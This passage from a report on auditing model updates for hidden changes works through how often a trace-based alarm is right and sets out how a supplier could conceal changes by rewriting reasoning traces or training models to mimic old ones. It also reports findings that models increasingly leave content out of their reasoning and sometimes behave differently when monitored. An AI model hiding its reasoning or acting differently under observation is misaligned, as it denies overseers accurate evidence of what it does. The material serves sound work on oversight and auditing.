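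Two entries in the table can also be too close together to tell apart. Fine-tuning and quantisation are only 1.4 apart, so a shift near one would usually fit the other too. The engineers would then need other evidence, such as test scores or an answer from the supplier.

If the supplier's model is closed, the engineers may have to build the library from an open model and hope that the same shifts appear in the closed one. A task's effects on a trace seem to transfer well between models, since Yin's classifier learned from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and still scored 83–85% on two newer models. The effects of training may transfer less reliably. In an earlier study, RL reduced the number of distinct correct solutions in most of the models but increased it in a Llama model.

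### How often an alarm is right

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if covert changes are rare. Suppose 1 update in 100 hides a covert change, and the test catches 90% of these with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 10,000 updates, 100 hide a change and 90 of them raise an alarm. The other 9,900 are honest, and 495 of them raise an alarm too. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

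90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

That figure assumes that the only false alarms are the 5% that a permutation test allows by chance. If harmless changes to settings, summarisers and server software make the test fire on 20% of honest updates, the probability that an alarm is right falls to about 4%.

A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same accuracy, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real changes and about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so when both tests fire, they are right about 77% of the time. But requiring both to fire misses 19% of covert changes instead of 10%.

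Two alarms are much less reliable if both tests react to the same harmless cause. If the second test repeated half of the first test's false alarms, about 248 honest updates would fail both tests, and two alarms would be right only 25% of the time.

| Evidence | Chance that the update hides a covert change |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 1% |
| One alarm | 15% |
| One alarm, then no alarm from an independent test | 2% |
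| Two alarms, with half of the false alarms shared | 25% |
| Two alarms from independent tests | 77% |

Running the same graph test on new prompts would add little, because lower precision or a new summariser would affect the results again. A better second test would compare answers to matched prompts, or compare the weights through model diffing.

The starting rate of covert changes is the least certain number here. If 1 update in 10 contains one, a single alarm is right 67% of the time. If 1 in 1,000 does, it is right less than 2% of the time. An alarm with a 15% chance of being right is a good reason to ask the supplier for an explanation, but is far too weak to support an accusation.

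### Concealment and declining visibility

Finding the cause of an alarm is harder if the supplier wants the traces to look normal. A supplier can rewrite a trace after the model produces it, as the defences against distillation show, or train the model to write traces that resemble the old ones. Both are easier if engineers publish the exact statistics they use. They could keep some prompts and measurements private, but they still couldn't be sure that a supplier they don't trust had sent the original traces.

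Models are also gaining control over what their reasoning shows. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little such control. By December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, had found that this was changing. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports declines in several of the properties that let people oversee a model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some of these declines were faster than they had expected.

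凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model tested. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the tests used explicit instructions, they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

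These results suggest that the engineers should use long, difficult problems, where a model probably has to write down more of its steps and hiding something consistently is harder. Both advantages could shrink as models improve.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the trace

When the engineers can't trust the trace, they can still examine the model's behaviour. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes actions and outputs among the evidence people can use to oversee a system. For a payments model, the engineers could compare which invoices each version approves, which files it opens and which tools it calls. They could also reuse the planted loopholes and matched invoices from the earlier tests, scoring only the answers. Test requests should look like ordinary work because AISI found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, as 凤凰网科技 also reports.

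Engineers can't detect a change from the model's behaviour if they never use its trigger. To find such a change, they need access to the weights or training records. Model diffing can suggest which topics to test, and secure hardware can prove which weights produced a response, but not how the supplier trained them. The earlier study of auditing agents found that training data can be especially useful.

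Most customers can get such evidence only if they arrange for it before anything goes wrong. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, treats audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents as parts of the same oversight. The engineers could similarly ask for their contract to include a dated record of every change to the model and its settings, access to the old version for some months after each update, and an outside auditor who can inspect the training records if the two versions differ in a way nobody can explain.
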